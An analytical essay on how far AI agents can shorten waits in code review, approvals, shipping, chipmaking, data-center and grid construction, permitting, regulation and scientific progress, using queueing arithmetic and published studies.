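Studies of public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, mostly don't find that agents' changes wait longer than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agent-written changes had a shorter median time to merge than human-written ones in every month studied. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the difference was statistically significant but negligible in size. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025)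 found that changes by OpenAI's Codex went through review about ten times as fast as human ones, but questions how thorough those reviews were.

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. Public projects may differ because programmers there often give agents small, routine tasks or merge the results without asking anyone for a review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agent-written changes were less likely to be reviewed than other changes, though the gap was shrinking.

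None of these comparisons can show how much agents lengthen the review queue, because human-written changes wait in the same queue. If agents double the number of changes and every change then waits three days instead of one, agent-written and human-written changes still wait equally long. Measuring the effect requires data from before and after a team adopts agents.

Much of that data comes from companies that sell tools for software teams. According to Faros AI figures quoted in *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026), teams that use AI heavily merge 98% more changes, and their review time is 91% longer. If review time means the whole time a change spends in review, Little's law implies that these teams have 3.8 times as many changes in review at any moment. That would explain why programmers feel swamped even though their team delivers almost twice as much.

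CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, found that throughput growth differed widely between teams. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that average throughput rose 59% in a year, but that most of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. At the median team, activity on drafts of new features grew by 15%, but Codacy's *AI Is Breaking Code Review* reports that less code reached the main version of the product than a year earlier. The two accounts disagree about whether the 59% refers to all activity or only to drafts, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

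AI can also shorten reviews when it helps the reviewers and not just the people submitting code, but it doesn't always do so. Velosa's *Acceleration Whiplash* cites a year-long study of 300 engineers at one company, where review time fell by 31.8% when AI was well integrated into their work. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that using agents in reviews was associated with shorter delays in two groups of projects and longer delays in a third.

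### How long finished code takes to reach users

Google's research program DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in mid-2025. Its report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), includes their answers on *lead time*, the time from saving a finished change to releasing it.

| Lead time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 9.4% |
| An hour to a day | 15% |
| A day to a week | 31.9% |
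| A week to a month | 28.3% |
| One to six months | 13.2% |
| More than six months | 2% |

More than 40% of respondents had a lead time of over a week. Lead time starts after the code is written, so it consists mostly of review, testing and waiting for a release. If a team spends one day writing a change and ten days getting it to users, instant coding would make the whole process at most 1.1 times as fast.

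In the same survey, people who relied more on AI reported higher throughput but also more instability, meaning more releases that need an urgent fix. A year earlier, DORA found that heavier AI use was associated with slightly lower throughput. Teams seem to have learned to deliver more with AI, but not yet as safely. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show that AI caused either the higher throughput or the instability.

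He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at their company. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow up an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are only partly reassuring, because the measures leave out outages and code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years.

### Purchases, contracts, compliance and hiring

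Outside software, companies seldom publish how long a document waits for approval or how much of that time anyone spends working on it. But *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that work done with agents depends heavily on people. The paper surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial in 2025, many of them in banking and corporate services. Of these, 74% relied mainly on people to judge the agent's output, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

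Agents have become far more capable since then, so companies may now let them run longer. But frequent stops add a lot of waiting time. If an agent needs 100 steps for a job and waits an hour for someone to respond after every ten, the job takes at least ten hours even if the steps are instant.

Purchases often need several approvals in a row. Suppose a request needs approval from five people, and it typically waits two working days for each person, who then spends half an hour reading it. Approval takes about ten working days, of which two and a half hours, or 3%, is work. An agent that did all the reading would barely change the approval date. Sending the request to all five people at once would cut the average to about 4.6 days, assuming the waits vary as randomly as in the queue model. But if one of them then asks for a different supplier, the others may have to review the request again.

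If two companies negotiate a contract over four rounds and each side takes three working days to answer, the negotiation takes 24 working days. If one company uses agents that answer within minutes, it takes about 12, and making those agents faster saves almost no more time. If both companies use agents, they could finish in an afternoon, unless a lawyer on either side has to approve every round.

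Compliance checks also depend on another organization's queue. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses an agent to help clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval and get them approved. The first hospital to use such an agent submits its requests sooner and with fewer gaps. If every hospital uses one, the insurer may receive more requests than its staff can handle, and everyone waits longer. The insurer could respond by using agents to approve the simple cases, since the wait comes from a queue and not from a period fixed by law.

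Hiring can run into the same problem, since applicants can use agents to apply for many more jobs. US federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job in 2023, compared with a target of 80. If everyone involved spends a total of 40 hours on it, which is a guess, that is about 7% of the working hours in those 100 days. Agents could sort the applications in minutes, but the job advertisement has to stay open for a while, candidates and managers have to find an hour when both are free, and the new employee may have to give notice elsewhere.

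### Ways to shorten the queue

Small adjustments to a crowded queue can save a lot of time. The table starts from the reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives 9.5.

| What the company does | Average time for reviewed changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 days | |
| Uses automated checks so that the reviewer can handle 12 a day | 0.4 days | Fees, and errors that both miss |
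| Lets one change in ten skip review | 0.7 days | Unseen errors in those changes |
| Lets half of the changes skip review | 0.2 days | Many more unseen errors |
| Has two reviewers share two such queues | 1 day | Each has to know more of the code |
| Makes every change take equally long to review | 1.05 days | Work to split up large changes |
| Accepts only 8.5 changes a day | 0.7 days | Lower output |

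#### Automated review

In LeadDev's 2026 survey, 28% of respondents used AI tools to review code, up from 17% in 2025. Anthropic's tool is one of the more thorough. According to Anthropic, it takes about 20 minutes to review a change and finds problems in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, so they lose little time to false alarms.

It costs $15 to $25 per review. At 44 changes per developer per month, as in the study by He and colleagues, that would be roughly $700 to $1,100 per developer each month. The company in that study was already spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, so reviewing every change this way could double its spending.

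A more serious problem is that the tool misses many bugs. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. Its human engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is clearly useful alongside human review. If it replaced human review, it might miss things that people notice, and a model reviewing its own code may miss a bug because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused it.

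#### Sampling

A company can have people check a random fifth of the work. This shows how often agents make mistakes but doesn't stop most of them. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 invoices contain a serious error and a reviewer catches half of those in the invoices she reads. Ten errors get through if she reads every invoice, and 18 get through if she reads a fifth. Sampling therefore suits work whose errors are easy to correct later. Showing that errors are rare also takes a large sample.

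#### Approval by level of risk

Reviewing the riskiest fifth of the work catches more problems than reviewing a random fifth, if the company can tell which changes are risky. If agents submit 30 changes a day, six need review, and the reviewer can handle ten. But risky changes take longer to read. If they take twice as long, she can review only five a day, and the queue keeps growing by one change a day.

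The size of a change is also a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have received quick approval, but would have stopped users from logging in. The automated reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it.

#### Fewer handoffs

Removing two of the five approvers in the purchasing example saves four of the ten days, more than an agent could save by doing all the paperwork. The company loses two chances to catch a problem, though a person who knows that four colleagues will also check may check less carefully.

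Software teams can avoid handoffs if they can test and release their part of the product without involving others. The foreword to DORA's 2025 report describes a trial of AI tools at Adidas. Teams that could work independently and got quick feedback became 20% to 30% more productive, while those whose code was closely tied to a central business system saw little or no benefit. Separating code from such a system can take years, although agents might speed up that work too.

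#### Limits on work in progress

By Little's law, a team that finishes ten changes a day and has 50 open changes takes five days on average to finish each one. If it allows only 20 open changes, each takes two days. Other ideas then wait to be started, so a customer who asks for a feature may not get it sooner. But the team can still drop or reorder those ideas, and less finished work goes out of date while it waits.

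Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends that programmers run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number. He also suggests reviewing several results in one sitting, because returning to a half-forgotten task takes time. The first result then has to wait for the others, so this works best when nobody needs that result urgently. *The Final Bottleneck* describes an open-source project with a harsher policy, which automatically closes changes from anyone it doesn't already trust. This protects the reviewers but also turns away good work by newcomers.

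### Which approvals are worth the wait?

An approval is worth keeping if the errors it stops cost more than the delay:

*p* × *D* > *c* × *w* + *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the reviewer stops a serious error, *D* is the damage it would have done, *c* is the cost of each day's delay, *w* is the number of days and *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a review delays a change by two days at $200 a day and takes $100 of the reviewer's time. If one review in 200 stops a serious error, reviewing pays off when such an error would do more than $100,000 of damage.

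When agents produce changes faster than people can review them, both sides of this inequality get worse. If the wait grows to ten days, an error has to cost more than $420,000 to justify the review. If the reviewer skims and stops an error in only one change out of 1,000, the threshold is $500,000 even with a two-day wait. Approving changes without reading them still causes a delay but prevents very little, so a company may do better to drop approval for most changes and require a careful review of the rest.

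DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because nearly 40% of its respondents work in teams that do well on both. This is good evidence that a company can release software quickly without constantly breaking it, but it doesn't show that a struggling team would become more reliable by removing its approvals. The successful teams may be fast because they already have good automated tests and can undo a bad change within minutes. Spotify revised its testing, its monitoring and the way it undoes changes after AI more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

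In 2025, DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm to teams that used more AI. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument, which some people make, that errors matter less when agents can fix them quickly. Faster repairs by today's agents could have changed the result since then, but they don't help with errors that nobody notices.

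Approvals also have benefits that the formula leaves out. A person who signs for a payment can be held responsible for it, which discourages fraud as well as carelessness. Reviewers learn how the system works by reading other people's code, and they need that knowledge when something breaks. A pause can also give people time to notice they are about to sign a contract they don't need. These benefits matter most when a company can't undo the decision, as with a payment to a criminal, the deletion of customer records or the publication of a trade secret. A two-day wait before any of those is worthwhile, provided the approver has time to read what they are approving.

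## How much can agents shorten shipping, construction and legal waiting periods?

In early August 2026, a shipment from China to the US West Coast typically took 37.6 days to get from the factory to the exit of the American port, according to Flexport's *Ocean Timeliness Indicator* (2026). Trucking it to a nearby warehouse adds a day or two, bringing the total to about 39. A ship traveling at 16 knots takes 15 days to cover the roughly 5,700 nautical miles from Shanghai to Los Angeles. In June, containers spent an average of 3.1 days at the terminal before a truck took them away, according to the Port of Los Angeles' *Operations Report* (2026).

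That leaves about 20 days for getting to the Chinese port, waiting for a ship, loading, stopping at other ports and unloading. Importers can usually file customs documents while the ship is at sea, so that work rarely delays the shipment. If we guess that paperwork and poor planning add five days elsewhere, removing them would cut the total to 34 days, a speedup of 1.15.

Agents could save more time when something goes wrong. According to Portcast's *Transit Time Trends Report Q2 2026* (2026), ships from China, Korea and Japan to North America mostly kept to their schedules at sea, but carriers canceled sailings and moved containers to later ships. If ships leave once a week, missing one delays a container by seven days, and an agent could rebook it within minutes.

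Money can shorten most of the rest. Extra port capacity prevents queues like those in Los Angeles, where containers waited 11 days for a truck at the peak of congestion. A cargo plane crosses the Pacific in about half a day but costs much more than a ship. DHL's *The peak season that broke the freight calendar* (2026) reports that demand for air freight is shifting toward chips and data center equipment, for which a month's delay costs far more than the flight.

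### A batch of chips

Chip factories make many chips at once on silicon disks called wafers. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that a wafer of 2-nanometer chips, the most advanced type, typically takes 120 days to make. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, promises 50 days, or 15 for urgent batches. These are only targets, since the company doesn't plan to start mass production until 2027. But if Rapidus can meet them, most of the 120 days isn't physically necessary. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for a machine or for the rest of their batch.

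Rapidus wants to save time by processing wafers one at a time. This reduces the number of wafers some machines can handle and raises production costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. An industry short of capacity may not want that tradeoff. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, couldn't meet demand even after expanding its 3-nanometer capacity to at least 160,000 wafers a month.

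Agents can help more with chip design. Ishimaru, of Rapidus, says a specialized chip takes about three years from first concept to delivery, and a wafer takes nearly six months to make. A new design usually goes through the factory at least twice, first as a test version and then in volume. Even if design and checking took no time, the two passes would take about 12 months, so the whole process would be at most three times as fast. If each pass took 50 days, the two would take 100 days, and the process could be at most 11 times as fast.

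### A data center and its power supply

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the facilities Epoch AI tracks, from just over one year to about 3.6 years.

Some equipment takes longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. A mid-2025 survey cited by Power Magazine found that large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that the biggest units now take three to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the boom. Builders can finish sooner only by avoiding the wait, which they do by ordering equipment before they need it, generating their own power, or finding a site that already has a connection.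 One such site is the former Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, whose substation will probably supply one of OpenAI's data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Suppose a company needs six months for planning and permits, 24 months for construction and three months to install and test the power supply. It orders the transformer once it has the permits, and delivery takes 29 months, close to the 128-week average. Apart from the transformer's delivery time, these figures are invented.

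| What changes | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 months | 1 |
| Planning and permits take no time | 32 | 1.19 |
| The company orders the transformer when planning starts | 33 | 1.15 |
| Planning and permits take no time and the transformer is in stock | 27 | 1.41 |

With normal planning, a transformer that the company orders on the first day arrives before the building is finished, but if agents make planning instant, it arrives five months afterward. Agents therefore make ordering early more important.

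### Why faster grid studies haven't meant faster connections

The wait is even longer for new power plants than for data centers. The American Public Power Association reports that in 2025 the median time from requesting a grid connection to signing an agreement was well over three years, and the median time from request to operation was more than five. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found a median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

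Before connecting a power plant, the grid operator simulates whether the extra power would overload any lines. This is mostly computation and engineering work, so it should suit automation. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) report in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* that new software cut the first phase of these studies from over two years to about 90 days at MISO, the operator for much of the central US. The software was a specialized simulation tool, not an AI agent, but it shows how much time faster analysis can save.

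MISO still postponed its schedule every month from January to June 2026. Across all regions, Campbell and colleagues found no strong evidence yet that power plants get connected faster.

*Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025) lists three study phases in MISO's planned process, of about 100, 105 and 60 days, followed by a contract negotiation of about 108 days. The plan totals 373 days, but the process actually takes three to four years, largely because developers drop out. Developers share the cost of new power lines, so when one leaves, MISO has to redo the study and the others may get a different bill, which may lead some of them to leave too. If all the studies were instant, the 108 days of negotiation would remain, making the process about 3.5 times as fast as planned. Repeating a study would also take almost no time, though developers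 would still need time to decide whether to stay.

Many plants in MISO's region miss their planned start date even after the agreement is signed. MISO attributed about 40% of those delays to the companies that own the power lines, 18% to regulators and 8% to supply chains. Agents could help with some of the paperwork behind these delays, but someone still has to build the lines.

### Building permits with fewer rounds of corrections

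Honolulu offers a measured case of AI shortening a permit process. Applicants there can use CivCheck, a tool that looks for missing documents and violations of the building code before city staff see the plans. Sequeira, in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, reports figures from the city and the vendor for small residential projects:

| | Before | With CivCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 73 days | 32.5 days |
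| Average number of review rounds | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Time per round | 21 days | 23 days |

The last row follows from the other two. Each round took about as long as before, so all the time saved came from having fewer rounds. CivCheck may not account for all of it, because Honolulu also replaced its permit software, and the applicants who use CivCheck may be more careful than the rest.

Seattle's times, often mentioned alongside Honolulu's, are estimates. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, the vendor's employees ran 29 past applications through the tool, and the city estimated how much sooner these could have passed the first check, for completeness, if applicants had fixed every error the tool found. That check would have taken 29 days instead of 54.5, or eight days if the tool could do all the checks. For the detailed review that follows, the city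 based its estimates on the records of similar projects that had already passed it. An average of six teams do this review in parallel, so sparing one team some work shortens the review only if that team is the slowest. The city estimated that the review would have taken 146 days instead of 161 if the tool had spared two of the teams one review each, or 117 days if it had removed one full round.

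The time such a tool can save also depends on who is holding up the application. Honolulu's planning director said that applicants account for at least half of the time an application takes. In Fairfax, Virginia, a permit for a new house takes 59 weeks, according to the city's *Permit Review Metrics*. The plans spend 51 of those weeks with city staff and eight with the applicant. If agents answered every question for the applicant instantly, the permit would still take 51 weeks. The city's total is unusually long partly because several departments also have to approve a plan for the land around the house.

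### Environmental reviews and mergers

US federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of major projects they fund or approve. The most thorough type of study is an environmental impact statement. Those finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). That was 28% less than in 2020.

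Regulations at the time gave the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft. If a project also needed a year of wildlife surveys to cover every season, instant paperwork and decisions would cut the 26 months to about 13.5, roughly a twofold speedup. If existing surveys were good enough, only the 45 days would remain. Agents that search old survey data could therefore save far more time than agents that just write the statement.

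A deadline doesn't guarantee a faster review. In 2023, Congress set a limit of two years for environmental impact statements and one year for a shorter type of study. Agencies that miss a deadline must tell Congress why, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports*. C3 News Magazine reported that 39% of the impact statements finished after the law passed took two years or less, up from 29% before.

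Merger law sets minimum waits. In the US, companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. If preparing the notification takes 20 days, agents could at best cut the total from 50 days to 30. If officials ask for more documents, a second 30-day wait usually starts once the companies have handed them over. If producing those documents takes six months, the total is about 260 days, and instant paperwork would cut it to 60, making the process more than four times as fast. In practice, officials often negotiate for more time to read the documents, and they can go to court to block the merger.

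Officials can end the first 30 days early, but only Congress can shorten the period set by law. A shorter period would make sense if agents helped officials read faster. Public comment periods are harder to shorten, because people also need time to hear about a project, talk to their neighbors and find an expert.

Regulators can act quickly when they want to. In June 2026, the federal energy regulator gave grid operators 60 days to propose faster ways of connecting data centers and other large users. Writing a new rule would have taken much longer, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators*. Politics can also add delays. In Texas, the governor ordered a moratorium that interrupted the grid operator's work on a group of connection requests, Utility Dive reports.

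### Having things ready before they are needed

A shop can deliver a lamp tomorrow even if the next one takes 39 days to arrive from China, as long as it has lamps in stock. Suppose it sells an average of ten a day, with a standard deviation of five. To have a 95% chance of not running out before a new order arrives, it needs a reserve on top of its expected sales of

1.645 × *σ* × √*L*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of daily sales and *L* is the delivery time in days. For the lamps, that is 51. Cutting the delivery time to 34 days lowers the reserve to 48, while an agent that predicted sales well enough to halve the uncertainty would lower it to 26. Faster delivery would also leave 50 fewer lamps in transit, but the customer gets a lamp the next day either way.

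Keeping stock works less well for expensive, custom-made equipment. A transformer built for one site may not suit another, so a spare is useful only if that project goes ahead. With a standard design, a company with ten planned sites could order a few transformers early and send each to whichever site is ready first. It could also reuse its building plans, though each site would still need its own permit and grid connection.

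Making a product near its buyers removes the ocean crossing, but someone has to build the factory first. It saves little time when shipping is a small part of the wait, as with chips that spend 120 days in the factory.

Ordering early can make a shortage worse if companies reserve production slots for projects they may never build, because everyone else then waits longer. Developers also request grid connections for many power plants that they don't go on to build. Of the capacity for which they requested a connection between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. Agents that can prepare an application in minutes could add many more speculative projects to the connection queue.

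Grid operators have responded by making such requests more expensive. After MISO introduced a penalty for dropping out during the first study phase, about half of the projects in the next group left before that phase began. SPP, MISO's neighbor to the west, will plan new power lines before anyone asks for them and charge developers a fixed fee to use the capacity. SPP expects the wait between the application deadline and a signed agreement to fall from at least 12 months to 180 days, although developers don't yet know whether they can afford the fee.

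### How fast can AI companies add computing power?

Research agents need chips and electricity for their experiments, so these delays also limit how fast a company's R&D compute can grow. Anthropic has named chip production, grid expansion and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits on AI progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*.

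A company can immediately get more computing power for research by diverting chips that serve its customers. If research already uses a fifth of its chips, this could increase research compute at most fivefold, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. It could also outbid other companies for existing data centers, but that wouldn't increase the world's supply.

New data centers take at least a year. The fastest project described by Quartz (2026), xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, aimed to reach one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear plant, in 12 months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown tenfold about every 23 months. But it predicts that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Even if agents improve a great deal this winter, they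 will have little effect on that timeline, because the sites that could open by then are already under construction or waiting for equipment.

Chip factories respond most slowly. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new one takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". TSMC has found some quicker ways to get more from its existing factories. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* describes how it is converting machines for older chips to make 3-nanometer ones, and TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reported in August that TSMC's expansion was running two to three months ahead of expectations. Agents could plausibly find more such improvements. But on Wei's figures, a factory started now won't reach full production until between late 2029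 and late 2031.

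## Do these delays set the pace of science and the economy as a whole?

A clinical trial or a chip factory can stay slow while science as a whole speeds up, because many projects run at once and new methods replace old ones. Forecasters who accept that such delays exist therefore disagree widely about their overall effect. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

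### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The 5 to 10 years start when such AI exists, and in February 2026 he said it clearly didn't exist yet. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and many experiments have to run one after another.

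He still expects a tenfold speedup because he thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. These are often new tools for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. He also thinks most of them don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

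Amodei adds that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which uses part of a bacterial immune system that he says scientists had known about since the 1980s. The example is weaker than this suggests, because scientists first saw the DNA sequences in 1987 but only showed in 2007 that they belong to an immune system. Gene editing followed about five years later. An important clue was that parts of the sequences matched the DNA of viruses. Other scientists had to read that viral DNA first, and much of the data was not available in 1990, even to a genius.

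He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. He thinks experiments take a minimum time and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times, but a huge number of projects may be able to run at once. In the terms used earlier for parallel work, he believes biology has a short span and a lot of work.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). They expect decades of progress within years despite such limits, mainly because the supply of AI research labor is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. This is a good argument for any field that is short of researchers, but where something else is scarce, it depends on whether extra labor can replace the missing input.

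### Why adoption could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to take decades to unfold. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Only the inventing happens inside AI companies, so their argument would hold even if AI research became arbitrarily fast.

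Electricity is their main precedent. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had done little to raise productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganized the work and changed whom they hired.

Learning from real use can also be slow when mistakes are harmful. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Organizations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so agents may have to learn it separately in each one.

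In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan still listed building products, changing workflows and dealing with regulation among the speed limits. They don't claim that every delay is bad. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. Slower adoption would have given hospitals time to find that out.

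### When the slowest tasks hold back the economy

Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so the scarcest ones limit total output. They call these tasks *weak links*. If AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI took over half of everything people do for pay, which is a third of GDP, the gain would still be less than a fifth.

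That calculation assumes nobody moves to other work. If everyone whose tasks AI took over were just as useful at the remaining tasks, as in Tadepalli's model, GDP would rise by almost 80%. An accountant can't quickly become a nurse, so the actual gain would start near the low end and rise over the years.

The full model does let people move, and machines also help produce the ideas for better machines. If machines keep improving as they have across US business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% per year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

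Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), argues that automation will arrive sooner than even Jones's fastest scenario assumes. That scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links.

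A weak link in this model is a task that people still do, however long it takes, so a long wait is not necessarily a weak link. An ocean crossing takes about two weeks, but it would count as largely automated in the model because a ship is a machine. An economy can grow a lot without its waits getting shorter. Container ships have become much larger over the past 50 years but not faster, so each crossing moves far more goods, which adds to GDP, while an importer waits about as long as before.

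### Is a tenth of science a chain of insights?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* offers a different explanation for Amodei's tenfold speedup. It divides a task into *E* decisions and calls a share ν of them novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions, and also check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide up the work. The total human effort is

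*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*ₑ + *c*ₔ) · *E*

where the three *c* terms are the effort per decision for checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents reduce these terms, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. In a simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, a much more capable agent lowered human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. Perfect checking and correction could only have lowered it to 0.30.

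According to the paper, the novel part of science is a series of insights, each of which depends on understanding the results of the one before. If these insights make up 10% of scientific labor and routine work makes up the other 90%, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up only the routine work can make science at most 10 times faster.

The 10% is an assumption for which the paper gives no source, so its match with Amodei's forecast isn't independent evidence for either. It is also a share of labor, whereas Amdahl's law requires a share of the time on the critical path. Thousands of scientists do routine work in parallel, so their total hours are a poor guide to how long anyone waits for that work.

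Faster thinking would also shorten the chain of insights, which adding agents can't do because each insight depends on the last. According to the paper, an AI system thinking 100 times as fast as a researcher could get through a year of serial insights in a few days. The table assumes that a century of research consists of 90 years of routine work and 10 years of serial insights.

| What changes | Time for a century of progress | Speedup |
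|---|---|---|
| Routine work is 10 times as fast | 19 years | 5.3 |
| Routine work is instant | 10 years | 10 |
| Routine work is 10 times as fast and insights 100 times | 9.1 years | 11 |
| Both are 100 times as fast | 1 year | 100 |
| Both are 100 times as fast, but 5 of the 90 routine years are waits | 6 years | 17 |

The limit of 10 therefore applies only while people, or agents no faster than people, supply the insights. That may be true of science today, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had poor research judgment. Once agents can supply good insights quickly, the waits in the last row, which the model leaves out, matter more than the time spent thinking.

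### Mathematics has almost nothing to wait for

Pure mathematics does not involve waiting for cells, ships or permits. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guessed that thinking and routine mathematical labor make up perhaps 90% of the field's bottleneck, and that AI could plausibly speed up the field tenfold.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both on October 26. By comparison, after Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians took about three years to work through it and write out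 the details.

People still need time to understand the result. A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but may not show a reader why. Someone has to find the main idea, simplify the argument and teach it to others before they can use the method on their own problems. Ravi (2026) expects human understanding to become the bottleneck in AI-assisted science, and notes that far more money and engineering go into producing and checking results than into explaining them.

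Whether that wait slows mathematics depends on who needs the result. An agent can build on a checked theorem the same day, without waiting for anyone to understand it. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture also settled Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two other central problems in the same field, because local smoothing implies both. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct doesn't have to wait either. But a mathematician who splits her time equally between proving theorems and studying other people's can at most double her studying, even if agents do all her proving. If agents publish ten times as many theorems, she will understand a smaller share of them.

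Mathematical results could therefore come much more than ten times as fast, while human understanding of mathematics grows perhaps twice as fast. OpenAI's proof alone can't confirm the faster pace of results, because it doesn't show how fast agents make progress on the thousands of less prominent questions. But it does show that checking a major proof can take about a day instead of years.

### Do the slow parts stay slow?

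The forecasts differ partly because they assume different values for the slow share of the work. Jones and Tonetti, who have the longest record of how that share has changed, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, halving about every 40 years. If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital).

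By that estimate, the slow share has shrunk substantially, but over decades. The numbers are fragile because Jones and Tonetti obtained the automation rates by asking ChatGPT to research them. If automation were half as fast, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people do would fall from 3.6 percentage points per year to 0.1.

Amodei argues that limits which are firm in the short run loosen later. For example, a new method might let researchers learn from cells what they used to learn from live animals. But they would have to compare the new method with the old one before trusting it, so the first project to use it would still be slow, and the time savings would come in later projects.

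Some questions would take a long time to answer even with a perfect method. Amodei notes that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone yet knowing it had. He hopes for reliable early signs of aging, but these would also need to be checked against the lives of real people.

### Do institutions hurry when it pays?

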